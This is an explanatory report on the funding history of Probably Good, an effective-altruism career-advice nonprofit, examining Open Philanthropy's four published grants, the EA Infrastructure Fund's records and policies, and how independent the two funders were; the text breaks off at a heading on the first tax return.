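# How Probably Good has been funded

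## What Probably Good does and who funds organisations like it

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Two brothers, Omer and Sella Nevo, announced it on 6 November 2020 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and to act on the answer. Probably Good publishes a career guide, career profiles and introductions to large global problems, and runs one-on-one advising calls and a job board. Donors cover the costs, and the main one on the public record is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

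Both founders had other jobs when they started. In the launch post, Probably Good introduced Omer as a vice president at Il Makiage, a cosmetics company that had bought his startup, and Sella as the head of Google's flood-forecasting project. They had helped found Effective Altruism Israel and spent several years advising people there on careers. With Probably Good, they were trying to offer career advice worldwide.

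### The gap beside 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, the best-known career adviser in effective altruism, concentrates on the problems it considers most pressing. In 2020 it focused mainly on longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, and especially on reducing existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who wanted to work on other problems had less advice available. 80,000 Hours had published a post about the gaps it saw in career advice, and the Nevos contacted its staff to ask how a new organisation could fill some of them.

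In a companion paper on their expected impact, the founders of Probably Good wrote that they thought global poverty and health, broader animal welfare work, climate change, mental health and scientific research were poorly served by career guidance. They found the existing guidance sparse and fairly shallow because no organisation was dedicated to providing it, though the newly founded Animal Advocacy Careers already served people committed to animal advocacy. They also thought that existing advice suited a small group of people in particular circumstances and overlooked people in mid-career or in professions that the usual recommendations ignored.

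The founders' answer was a principle they called agnosticism. When a recommendation depends on an unsettled moral or factual question, the adviser should say which assumptions make the career look promising and let the reader judge them. But the founders did not intend to stay neutral on questions that good evidence or professional consensus had settled.

They also treated the breadth as an experiment. They hoped that offering a little in many areas would show them where demand was unmet, and they were open to specialising later, perhaps as a "router" that helps people with a first decision and then refers them to an expert organisation. Early donors were therefore partly funding a search for what the organisation should focus on.

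The name came from the same caution. Several readers of the launch post disliked it, and one thought it suggested a lack of ambition. Omer Nevo replied that he worried more about people trusting the advice too much than about people thinking it poor. Another commenter liked the name because it suggested a plan to raise many readers' impact moderately, whereas 80,000 Hours aimed to raise fewer readers' impact by a lot.

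The gap has probably widened since. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. Probably Good's staff wrote in a comment under their March 2025 post, *New guides on how to (actually) get a job*, that this shift made broader career guidance more necessary. They had an interest in thinking so, but the need seems unlikely to have shrunk.

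### Three routes to impact

The founders expected their advice to do good by three routes, and the differences between them bear on why a funder might pay.

The direct route to impact is helping more people move into careers that do a lot of good. The founders argued from moral uncertainty. Because nobody can be sure which cause matters most, they thought it plausible that work on all of the leading causes is very important, and that helping someone into any of them is therefore valuable.

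Probably Good could also have an indirect effect by growing the effective altruism movement. Newcomers look for career advice, and advice that accepts their existing values may bring them into the movement and keep them there. The founders cited the 2018 EA Survey, in which more than half of the participants named 80,000 Hours as an important factor in their getting involved. This is decent evidence that career advice can recruit people, but weaker evidence for Probably Good in particular, because the survey reached only people who had already joined and 80,000 Hours has a narrower focus.

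The founders called the last route semi-direct. Some people would suit a top-priority career eventually but won't take one now, perhaps because they are committed to working on climate change or don't want to move abroad. An easier first step might lead them to a bigger one later. The founders offered little evidence for this. They pointed out that most local EA groups take a similarly open approach, and called that at least suggestive. But the approach's popularity among organisers doesn't show how many people go on to take the second step, and the founders gave no figures for that.

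The semi-direct route conflicts somewhat with agnosticism, because it treats certain careers as stops on the way to better ones. In practice this may help with fundraising, since donors could support Probably Good without agreeing on what it is for. If someone leaves advertising for a climate charity, a donor who ranks climate work highly can count that as a success in itself, and a donor who shares 80,000 Hours' priorities can count it as a first step.

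### What it offers, and since when

The written material came first. According to the EA Forum's *Probably Good* topic page, the founders put an alpha version of the website online on 1 March 2021 and a beta version on 27 October 2021. The beta had more than twice the content, divided into a career guide, career profiles and articles on core concepts. Probably Good still advised the vast majority of people to start with 80,000 Hours. It recommended its own site as a first introduction only if there was a particular reason, such as a reader's aversion to longtermism.

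Probably Good did not announce the full guide until 16 May 2023, when it also announced a redesigned site. According to a summary by BetterEvaluation, a site that collects evaluation resources, readers begin with their own values and how to compare global problems, then learn to judge a role by the size of the problem, the leverage the role gives them and how well it fits them. In July 2025 the staff heavily revised the text, and *New guide for people interested in impactful careers* introduced a version in eight chapters with more on the job hunt. Probably Good has also posted profiles on monitoring and evaluation, medicine, communications and operations, among others.

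The founders planned to offer a small amount of one-on-one advising from the start, partly to learn who their audience was. Formal applications opened with the new site in May 2023. The staff later stopped the programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch. Probably Good reopened advising on 18 April 2025 to people at any career stage, and credited 80,000 Hours with a good deal of help in the design.

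The job board is the newest of the four main services. In August 2023 Probably Good published only a list of other organisations' boards and highlighted the one at 80,000 Hours. It opened its own board on 6 May 2024. According to Probably Good (2026), the board held more than 1,600 roles by 29 May 2026, and users could set email alerts for new ones. The organisation has also tried headhunting for employers and running group workshops. Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) explains that it had paused both by May 2026 so that its advisors could concentrate on advising.

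AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, is one of many causes Probably Good covers. Its April 2025 post *From biosecurity to mental health* presented an introduction to AI safety and a profile of careers in AI safety and governance, along with overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth, and an introduction to effective giving. Probably Good published a piece on farmed animals in February 2026 and one on the wider social effects of advanced AI that May. When a reader asked how it differs from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good answered that 80,000 Hours focuses more on longtermism, existential risk and AI, while it aims to cover many causes. A general grant to Probably Good therefore supports AI safety careers only as one part of a much wider range of work.

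### How the two funders work

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff look into possible grants and recommend some of them, and Good Ventures pays. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director said that for most of its history the organisation had mainly been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Because of this arrangement, a single grant can appear on both Open Philanthropy's list and Good Ventures' list, and adding the lists together would count the money twice.

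The staff choose grants in two stages. They first pick causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much further funding could achieve. Within a cause, they then look for the most expected impact per dollar. Coefficient Giving (2025) gave lead poisoning as a case where this is fairly tractable, since people can measure lead in blood, spices and paint. Where the final goal is hard to measure, the staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Career advice looks closer to the second case, because its impact depends on how people's actions years after a call differ from what they would have done without it, and nobody observes what they would have done.

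The name changed on 18 November 2025, mainly because the organisation no longer worked almost entirely for one foundation. It directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the outside money at more than $300 million over two years. For comparison, Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion with its help.

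One of the lesser reasons for the new name was that the old one, chosen in 2014, was partly meant to signal unusual transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they found they could not keep this up as the organisation grew. A new website launched with the new name. It has no central database, and instead presents each former programme as a fund with its own selection of featured grants. A grant's absence from a fund's page is therefore poor evidence that the grant was never made.

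The other relevant funder is the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), one of several funds run by EA Funds. It pools donations from many people and makes grants to projects that support effective altruism. Donors choose the fund, and its managers decide which applications to support. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, EA Funds' page for prospective donors, gives disagreement with the managers' views as the main reason to donate elsewhere. The fund's aims include exposing more people to the movement's principles and recruiting talented people to work on important problems. Both are close to what the Nevos hoped career advice would do, so Probably Good is the kind of organisation that could apply.

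EAIF works on a smaller scale than Open Philanthropy. Its payout reports list the grants made in a period, sometimes with explanations. The report for the second quarter of 2024 covers $1,386,854 for 41 grantees, an average of about $34,000. Open Philanthropy gave Probably Good $3,005,800 in four published grants over roughly two and a half years.

### What a published grant leaves out

"General support" is one of a few standard terms funders use to describe grants. It means the recipient may spend the money on any of its work. Probably Good could use general support to hire an advisor or pay a web designer, or keep it for next year, and the funder's entry for the grant would be the same.

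A project grant pays for a stated activity, such as online career guides. The reader learns more from this, but the grant may make extra work possible in a different area. Suppose an organisation has set aside $100,000 of its own for guides and then receives a $100,000 project grant for guides. It can move its own money to advising. The funder's record will then show a grant for guides, and the organisation will have spent the whole grant on guides, but the grant will have made extra advising possible.

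The award date is the month a funder lists for a grant, which may not be the month the money was paid or spent. Open Philanthropy dates the first of its four published grants to February 2022. On 12 April 2022, Probably Good announced what is almost certainly the same grant, and wrote that it would sustain the work for the next 18 months, with the great majority going towards new staff. That period would end in August 2023 if counted from February, or in October 2023 if counted from April. A chart of awards by year would therefore put the whole sum in 2022, although Probably Good planned to use it through much of 2023.

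A budget would show most of what a published grant leaves out, because it sets expected income from every source against expected costs. A published grant records one transfer from one funder. It omits other donors, savings, the amount the organisation asked for and any failed applications. It also omits unpaid work. Volunteers did plenty of this in Probably Good's early years, including designing the beta website and helping with research for the profiles. But in October 2021, four months before the first published award, the organisation was advertising paid jobs for researchers, copy editors and web developers. It must have had money from another source by then, or expected some soon, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants doesn't show which.

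## Open Philanthropy's four published grants

Open Philanthropy has published records of four grants to Probably Good. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid them, also lists each grant, with the same amount and purpose.

| Award date | Amount | Type | Stated purpose | Open Philanthropy's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $300,000 | General support | Any of its work | Other Areas |
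| February 2023 | $455,800 | Project grant | Online content, including career guides and profiles | Effective Giving & Careers |
| May 2024 | $250,000 | Project grant | Online content, including career guides and profiles | Effective Giving & Careers |
| September 2024 | $2,000,000 over two years | General support | Any of its work | Effective Giving & Careers |

The four grants total $3,005,800, and the last one makes up about two thirds of that. The last grant is also the only one with a published term. Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* lists the month it was awarded.

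Each description is two to four sentences long. *Probably Good — General Support*, Open Philanthropy's entry for February 2022, describes Probably Good as an organisation that has written a career guide and several career profiles. By September 2024, Open Philanthropy was calling it a "talent organization" and listing its one-on-one advising, online guides and job board. None of the four descriptions mentions AI or any other specific cause.

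### How the stated aim changed

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy placed the grant within its work on "growing and empowering the EA community", and it used the same phrase a year later. In May 2024 it instead described its aim as helping people "use their careers and donations to help others as much as possible", and it repeated this in September.

Read on their own, the four grant descriptions suggest that Open Philanthropy changed its view of Probably Good's purpose. The founders had hoped both to move people into better careers and to bring newcomers into effective altruism, but the descriptions seem to drop recruitment in favour of careers.

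But the funder made the same change for other grantees. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's *High Impact Professionals — General Support* used the old phrase for a group that helps experienced workers move into higher-impact jobs. The funder used the new phrase for the same group in 2025. Open Philanthropy also used the old phrase to describe its November 2023 grant to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their equity to charity. Good Ventures' *Giving What We Can — General Support (February 2024)* uses the new phrase for a group that asks people to pledge part of their income. The switch therefore probably came in the winter of 2023–24, though staff may have written some descriptions well after the award month. Probably Good's own grants can't narrow the date further, because it had no published grant between February 2023 and May 2024.

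*Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) explains that the programme behind these grants was formerly called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing). Melanie Basnak ran it day to day from May 2024, and James Snowden oversaw it. Good Ventures' own database puts the May 2024 grant under "Effective Altruism", a different category from the one in Open Philanthropy's list.

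The programme started in July 2022, five months after the first grant, so it cannot have recommended that grant. Open Philanthropy filed the first grant under "Other Areas", a category that also included advocacy on European monetary policy and an app to reduce political polarisation, and did not say which staff had recommended it. The other three grants belong to the programme.

This probably explains why AI doesn't come up. Effective Giving & Careers is part of Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing portfolio, and a separate programme covers careers that reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The health and wellbeing staff had little reason to mention AI in such a short description. But they didn't exclude it, and a grant for career profiles could cover AI safety as easily as medicine.

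### What the programme's staff hoped for

Open Philanthropy's *Effective Giving and Careers* makes the general case that a career spent on important and neglected problems is likely to do much more good than most, and that people who want such a career lack good guidance. Advice that filled this gap was one way to pursue the programme's aim of improving the lives of humans and animals.

By March 2025 the programme was supporting three organisations that give career advice. High Impact Medicine, which advises doctors and medical students, and High Impact Professionals were targeted at people who already have valuable skills. Basnak and Snowden described the third, Probably Good, as the "broad and more scalable approach", with a heavier focus on students. Scale is attractive because another reader of an online guide costs almost nothing, but a typical student has less experience to redirect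 than a typical doctor.

Of the $28 million the programme had committed so far, about $3.5 million was for careers and about $20 million was for groups that raise money for effective charities. Basnak and Snowden gave careers a smaller share mainly because they thought global health work was shorter of money than of people, relative to work on catastrophic risks. They were considering a larger share for careers because they had assessed the three organisations and were "impressed with their track record and potential". In the same post, they wrote that it was too early to say how the careers grants had gone. The $2,000,000 grant was only six months old at the time. The two statements are consistent if the praise was for work the organisations had already done.

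A year later, Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) gave another reason to value Probably Good. It noted that 80,000 Hours had turned mainly to AI safety, and called Probably Good increasingly valuable for young professionals interested in global health and animal welfare. Probably Good describes its own scope more broadly, including AI safety among many causes. Coefficient Giving seems to be funding the whole organisation while valuing some parts of its work more than others.

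The same post gives the programme's only worked example of what Probably Good achieves. Miri Muntean, an implementation consultant in her mid-twenties, found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship in late 2021. She says its material helped her decide to apply to a charity-founding course run by Ambitious Impact. In 2024 she co-founded the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public clinics. The initiative helped the Nigerian state of Katsina pass a policy to fund contraceptives. Coefficient Giving projects that the initiative's 2026 work there will protect more than 60,000 couples and save over 100 lives in a year.

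We can learn little about the grants from Muntean's story, because she found the guide before Open Philanthropy's first published award. Ambitious Impact, a grantee of the same programme, also trained her, so the two organisations would have to share the credit. The programme also chose this example itself. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that career support can be harder to evaluate than the rest of its portfolio and that the effects of a career change can take years to become clear.

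### How fast the funding grew

If each earlier grant had lasted exactly until the next one, the $300,000 from February 2022 would have covered 12 months. The $455,800 from February 2023 would have covered 15 months, at about $365,000 a year, and the $250,000 from May 2024 would have covered four months, at $750,000 a year. The September 2024 grant provides $1,000,000 a year.

Only the last of these figures uses a published term, so the steady, steep growth they suggest is uncertain. For the first grant, the assumption is probably wrong. Probably Good expected that money to last 18 months, which would make it $200,000 a year, and that period overlaps with the next grant by at least six months. The $750,000 figure is even less reliable. Four months is a short time for a project on guides and profiles, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have expected the money to last well beyond September. They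 may also have given it as a stopgap while they considered a larger grant.

A cruder calculation avoids guessing about each grant. The first three total $1,005,800, which averages about $390,000 a year over the 31 months from February 2022 to September 2024. On that basis, the last grant raised the yearly rate to about 2.6 times what it had been. This still assumes that Probably Good had used up the earlier money by September 2024. If some was left, it had been spending less of Open Philanthropy's money each year than this average, and the increase was larger.

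### Compared with the programme's other grants

The $2,000,000 grant is large by the programme's standards, but not its largest. The programme gave Founders Pledge twice as much over the same length of time (Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*). It gave slightly more to Giving What We Can (Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support (November 2024)*), less to Ambitious Impact, which helps people found new charities (Good Ventures' *Ambitious Impact — General Support (2025)*), and far less to High Impact Professionals (Open Philanthropy's *High Impact Professionals — General Support (2025)*).

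| Grantee | Award date | Amount | Published term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | March 2025 | $4,000,000 | Two years | $2,000,000 |
| Founders Pledge | November 2023 | $2,250,000 | Two years | $1,125,000 |
| Giving What We Can | November 2024 | $2,200,000 | None | Unknown |
| Probably Good | September 2024 | $2,000,000 | Two years | $1,000,000 |
| Ambitious Impact | March 2025 | $1,250,000 | Two years | $625,000 |
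| High Impact Professionals | 2025 | $251,110 | Two years | About $126,000 |

The two grantees above Probably Good raise money for charities, and the programme can judge them partly by how much they raise. Among the careers organisations, Probably Good received by far the largest grant, about eight times the size of the one to High Impact Professionals for the same two years.

The programme's three grants to Probably Good total $2,705,800, roughly three quarters of the approximately $3.5 million it had spent on careers by March 2025. High Impact Professionals had received $451,110 in two grants, which leaves about $340,000 for High Impact Medicine, though that figure is very approximate because the $3.5 million is rounded. The programme's staff described a split between targeted and broad approaches, and most of the money went to the broad ones. Probably Good's $1,000,000 a year was also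 a tenth of the programme's usual annual budget of $10 million.

### What the descriptions leave out

Open Philanthropy used to explain grants at more length. Its *Global Animal Partnership — General Support (2016)* concerns a $500,000 grant, a quarter the size of Probably Good's largest, to a group that certifies farm animal welfare. The staff gave background on the cause, set out what the group would invest in, and explained how this would help. They thought a stronger certification scheme was more likely to become the benchmark that campaigners could press companies to adopt.

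The descriptions of the Probably Good grants contain nothing comparable. They include no targets, such as a number of advising calls or career changes, and no indication of whether the second year's money depended on results in the first. They also include no estimate of cost-effectiveness and no reason for the increase in 2024.

Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reported that its careers grantees had together "exceeded expectations" in 2025 on measures that included career changes, changes of career plan and pledges to give away 10% of income. The programme's staff didn't publish those expectations or separate results for Probably Good. Their open questions included how much to value different kinds of career change, and whether they were too drawn to fundraising because it is easier to measure. Without an answer to the first question, a count of career changes is hard to turn into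 a cost-effectiveness estimate.

Programme staff have estimated the benefits of other careers grants. In 2026 the programme ran an open call for careers organisations, and Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced $13,075,301 for 28 of them. The staff modelled about 85% of the grants and expected each dollar to produce about $5,500 of social benefit on average, but warned that the numbers were early and uncertain. They judged career-advising and fellowship programmes by how many high-impact career moves each could bring about for its budget. They may well have assessed Probably Good in a similar way, but they haven't published such an assessment. Applying the $5,500 average to Probably Good would be unsafe because most of that money went to fellowships and placements, which work quite differently from an online guide.

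The most likely explanation for the increase is that Probably Good had become a bigger organisation. It had opened its job board in May 2024 and was no longer mainly a publisher of guides, so a grant for online content would have covered less of its work. The favourable assessment that Basnak and Snowden mentioned may have come before the award and helped to justify it, but they didn't date it. Basnak took over in May 2024, which could also have mattered. The programme received extra money from an internal top-up at the end of 2024, but that was too late to explain a September award unless the staff expected it.

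### Whether the funder renewed the grant

The two-year term ran to about September 2026, and it is unknown whether the grant was renewed. Open Philanthropy's list of grants on 17 November 2025, the day before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, had none to Probably Good after September 2024. Coefficient Giving didn't announce one in its 2026 posts on the programme either, the latest of which is dated 27 August.

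A renewal would fit what the programme has published. Basnak and Snowden expected to spend about 65% of their budget on renewals through 2028. In March 2026 the programme had nearly three times its usual funding for the year and planned multi-year support for its best grantees and top-ups for experiments. *Request for Proposals*, the call for careers organisations, named Probably Good as a current grantee, which is unsurprising because its grant had about six months left.

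Coefficient Giving's partial list of winners from that call does not include Probably Good, which is weak evidence against a renewal. *Request for Proposals* says that existing grantees with renewable grants would have their general support reviewed on the usual schedule, and needed to apply only if they wanted a top-up. If Probably Good's grant was renewable, the renewal decision would have been made outside the call.

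Basnak and Snowden wrote that their programme was the largest funder of most of its grantees, and that most would probably have to shrink or close without it. They didn't single out Probably Good, but they thought careers organisations were unlikely to raise much from donors outside effective altruism. Fundraising groups had more options, and the programme generally capped its support for the established ones at half. The other funders they named were Meta Charity Funders and EAIF, which tend to back newer projects with smaller, shorter grants.

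## What the EA Infrastructure Fund's records show

None of EAIF's payout reports from late 2020 to March 2024 lists a grant to Probably Good. For more than half of that period, the fund's managers described nearly every grant they made, so the lack of a listing is fairly good evidence that EAIF didn't fund Probably Good in those months. From January 2022 to mid-June 2023, however, they described only a few of their grants, so the reports could easily have left one to Probably Good out.

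| Period | Number | Total | Grants described |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 round | 8 grantees | $433,500 | All |
| First quarter of 2021 | 26 grants | $1,221,178 | All |
| May–August 2021 | 42 grants | $1,700,346 | All |
| September–December 2021 | 68 grants | $2,445,941 | All but two |
| January 2022 to mid-June 2023 | 347 recommended applications | $13,345,512 | Nine examples |
| Mid-June 2023 to March 2024 | 41 grants | $1,386,854 | All but one |

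EAIF paid out the earliest round on 1 December 2020, according to EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020). That was less than a month after the Nevos announced Probably Good, so the round is not very informative. The three rounds from 2021 are more informative, because Probably Good was then a young project looking for its first staff and EAIF was funding many similar projects.

### Grants that the reports could miss

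EAIF's managers can make anonymous grants or refer applicants to private donors, who don't have to report anything publicly. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) mentions both options for applicants who would find a public report difficult. Some recipients ask EAIF to leave a grant out of its report.

If EAIF gave Probably Good an undisclosed grant in the last four months of 2021, it was a very small one. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) leaves out two grants, worth $11,667 together, at the recipients' request. It describes the anonymous grants, which paid for things like a laptop and community organising in India. It also describes the five applications that EAIF referred to private funders, for $261,530 in all. Three of those recipients are named, and none is Probably Good. The two anonymous ones were planning a large new project and writing cryptocurrency trading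 software.

The list for June 2023 to March 2024 includes at least four anonymous grants for projects that help people with their careers. EAIF gave $233,000 for career advising and community building among UK civil servants, $12,076 towards running a job board, and $8,000 for a career guide for people outside the United States. It also gave about $47,000 to plan a possible organisation that would guide people with defence experience towards careers reducing existential risk. None of these grants is a good match for Probably Good. It had no job board when EAIF awarded the job board grant in July 2023, and it was already established, so it didn't fit the grant for planning an organisation. Its advice also wasn't specific to civil servants, people outside the United States or people with defence experience.

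The large gap in EAIF's records is in the middle. In June 2023, Barnes and Zhang (2023) explained that EAIF had stopped prioritising payout reports because its staff were short of time. In 2022 EAIF recommended funding 264 applications for $11,265,585, and by early June 2023 it had recommended another 83 for $2,079,927. The nine grants Barnes and Zhang highlighted were all from 2023. They also counted 11 referrals to private funders, worth $69,289, without naming the recipients. The gap begins a month before Open Philanthropy's first published award to Probably Good and covers the date of the second.

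For the rest of the grants, Barnes and Zhang pointed readers to EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants made by all four of its funds between 2017 and 2025. Searching the database by grantee would show whether EAIF made Probably Good a public grant in this period, which cannot be determined from the payout reports. It would not rule out a confidential grant, because the database omits those.

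Searching for the founders' names could produce a false match. Sella Nevo also teaches a Tel Aviv University course, *Making a Difference*, with Dan Lahav, the co-founder of Pattern Labs. The syllabus includes a lesson on how to compare the impact of careers and find one that fits, as well as material on risks from AI. A grant to Nevo and Lahav for teaching this course would not be funding for Probably Good, even though the subject overlaps.

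### The rule on Open Philanthropy's grantees

From late 2021, EAIF had a reason not to fund Probably Good that was unrelated to the quality of its work. The report *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), published that November, announced a tentative rule that EAIF would by default not fund an organisation that was already an Open Philanthropy grantee and planned to apply there for renewed funding.

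The managers' main worry was that an organisation might end up with more money than Open Philanthropy had chosen to give it. For example, if Open Philanthropy decided that $300,000 was the right size for a project and EAIF then added $100,000, the project would have $400,000, which Open Philanthropy may have considered and rejected. The managers also wanted to avoid having two sets of staff assess the same organisation, and they thought grants to larger organisations were mostly outside EAIF's expertise.

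They acknowledged that several funders would ideally share the cost of an organisation with a large budget. This is a serious objection to the rule, because an organisation that can only go back to its main funder is in trouble if that funder loses interest.

The rule made an exception for applicants that could explain why neither past nor future Open Philanthropy grants could cover the request. For example, an applicant might need a modest amount of money quickly for an unexpected opportunity, or might want money restricted to a purpose that Open Philanthropy wasn't supporting. Individuals on Open Philanthropy's fellowships and early-career funding could apply as before.

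The rule applied to Probably Good from February 2022 if it already planned to ask Open Philanthropy for more funding. It very likely had such plans at some point, since it received three further awards. The exception for a different purpose would have been hard to use at first, because the February 2022 grant was general support and almost nothing Probably Good did was clearly outside it. The awards of February 2023 and May 2024 were for online content, so once the first grant had run out, Probably Good could have argued that advising needed separate money. The general support grant of September 2024 would have weakened that argument.

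The rule can't explain why EAIF's reports for 2021 don't include Probably Good, because Probably Good had no published Open Philanthropy grant then. Probably Good may never have applied to EAIF, or EAIF may have turned it down. EAIF funded 26 of the 58 applications it considered in the first quarter of 2021, and Daniel and colleagues put the acceptance rate for the next period at 71%. These rates make it somewhat more likely that Probably Good didn't apply, though an average acceptance rate is weak evidence about any one organisation.

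It is unclear whether the rule still stands. EA Funds did not mention it when announcing in 2023 that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. A reader commented that such grantees seemed to be ineligible by default and asked whether this would change. Two of the original reasons for the rule still apply, since two independent funders can give the same applicant too much money and can waste time by both assessing it. But one stated aim of the separation was to make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on a single funder, and the rule works against that.

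### How independent the two funders were

If EAIF had funded Probably Good, donors might have taken the grant as a second opinion in the organisation's favour. In 2022 and early 2023, that opinion would have been less independent than it looked.

EAIF was running short of money by late 2021. It expected to grant more than $5 million that year, but donors had given it only $1.4 million from January to November. Its managers thought that only large funders such as Open Philanthropy might be able to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy had already given it $500,000 to grant to other projects. Claire Zabel investigated that grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* describes it as part of work to grow the community of people trying to improve the long-run future.

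Much larger sums followed. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records two Open Philanthropy grants totalling $7,783,000 over two years, shared between EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund, another of EA Funds' four funds. Open Philanthropy also recommended $4,929,000 for EAIF alone some time after its February 2022 support.

The two funders also shared people. Max Daniel became EAIF's chair in mid-2021, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022, and held both positions until August 2023. Zabel supervised him at Open Philanthropy. She also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly met the head of EA Funds to hear updates and give advice. Over the year before the separation, Open Philanthropy paid EA Funds' entire operations budget, which EA Funds put at around $700,000 a year.

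None of this proves that Open Philanthropy controlled EAIF's decisions. Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its grants and, as an organisation, saw little of what EA Funds did. But some of its influence came from fund managers deferring to it without being asked. EA Funds reported that some managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who assessed EA Funds thought necessary.

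In August 2023 the two organisations began to separate. Daniel stepped down as EAIF's chair, and the head of EA Funds arranged to meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. EAIF expected about $67,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to about $200,000. It thought it could make good use of $800,000 a month.

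The match gave other donors more say over how much EAIF received, but two thirds of each matched sum came from Open Philanthropy. By 21 December 2023, about six weeks before the match ended, EA Funds counted only $1.3 million of EAIF's $3.5 million as filled.

By 2025, the separation had gone further, and Open Philanthropy no longer funded EA Funds' grantmaking, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, in which Caleb, Zach and Oscar announced a merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy still paid for operations. Its *EA Funds operating expenses* (2025) describes two grants totalling $602,000, mostly for the salaries of staff who handle operations and grant logistics. An EAIF grant made now would therefore be a judgement much more independent of Open Philanthropy than one made in 2022.

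The ties between the funders were also mainly through a different part of Open Philanthropy from the one that made most of Probably Good's grants. Zabel and Daniel worked on growing the longtermist community. Three of Probably Good's four grants came from the programme in the global health and wellbeing portfolio, and the staff who chose them had not been advising EAIF.

### What EAIF wanted from a career organisation

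EAIF's managers published more of their reasoning about small career organisations than Open Philanthropy did about Probably Good. Their grant to Effective Thesis is the closest comparison. Effective Thesis helps students choose research topics that could do a lot of good, find supervisors and plan research careers. Like Probably Good, it combines written material with individual help, but for a narrower audience.

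In 2021 EAIF gave Effective Thesis $239,200 to run and expand for a year. The money covered the equivalent of three full-time staff working on management, content and coaching, as well as contractors and other costs. Michael Aird, who assessed the application, thought Effective Thesis's impact so far was "decent but not amazing". He recommended the grant because he thought the problem was worth working on, the plans were good and the results were reasonable for an organisation that had run for several years on little money. His support for another grant would depend on what Effective Thesis did with this one.

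EA Funds' *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2020) includes $20,000 for Effective Thesis, so EAIF's managers had seen what it could do with a small grant before they offered a large one. They treated High Impact Medicine similarly, granting it $12,500 at the end of 2021, and Open Philanthropy later supported it too. Probably Good may have skipped this step, since its first published grant from EAIF or Open Philanthropy was $300,000.

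That first grant was within EAIF's range. It was about $200,000 a year, less than Effective Thesis received for one year. By the standard Aird described, an organisation needed a sensible plan for a real problem and enough of a record to justify funding its next year, but it didn't need to have proved a large impact. Probably Good had a shorter record than Effective Thesis in 2021, so it might have had to start with a smaller sum.

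By 2023 the fund's managers were short of money. When Training for Good applied that year for $114,411 to run a fellowship in EU technology policy, the managers noted that three of the five people in the fellowship's first group already had permanent jobs in the field. This reasoning would have been relevant to Probably Good, because an online guide can't easily produce a figure like that when most of its readers never report back.

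They also considered how much the podcast *Hear This Idea* overlapped with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Daniel estimated that more than a quarter of its listeners did not listen to the 80,000 Hours podcast, and thought the overlap reduced the difference *Hear This Idea* made. Probably Good would have faced the same question, since until late 2021 it sent most people to 80,000 Hours first. Its best answer was probably that it covered causes and professions that 80,000 Hours left out.

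Since then, Probably Good has come to need more money than EAIF could easily provide. Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF* reports that EAIF made 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's largest grant alone gave Probably Good $1 million a year. Besceli (2025) expected EAIF to grant $2.8 million in 2025, and wrote that it needed to raise $1.9 million to continue at the same level in 2026. If Open Philanthropy's support ended, replacing it would take more than a third of EAIF's grants in a year when it gave $2.8 million.

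## Probably Good's own account of its budget, growth and results

Probably Good announces most of its news on the EA Forum, but none of the titles of its listed posts there suggests a budget, a fundraising appeal or a funding gap. The Forum's topic page and Probably Good's profile there together cover November 2020 to May 2026. Probably Good sought volunteers in 2021, staff in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and a chief executive in 2024.

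Probably Good may have raised money privately, or it may not have needed small donors while Open Philanthropy was funding it. Open Philanthropy is the only funder it thanks in its posts about grants and hiring. In May 2026, Probably Good announced plans to grow another tenfold but did not estimate the cost. The Forum's topic page lists its funding from Open Philanthropy as $300,000 as of July 2022. By late April 2025, no editor had added the later grants, which make up nine tenths of the total.

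In its April 2022 announcement, Probably Good attributed the first grant to Open Philanthropy's "new grantmaking program for EA and global health and well-being", and thanked Zachary Robinson in particular for an easy process. The programme did not officially start until July 2022, so Open Philanthropy's staff probably made a few grants for it beforehand, and filed this one under "Other Areas" because the programme had no category yet. If so, all four grants came from the same programme.

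### The first tax return

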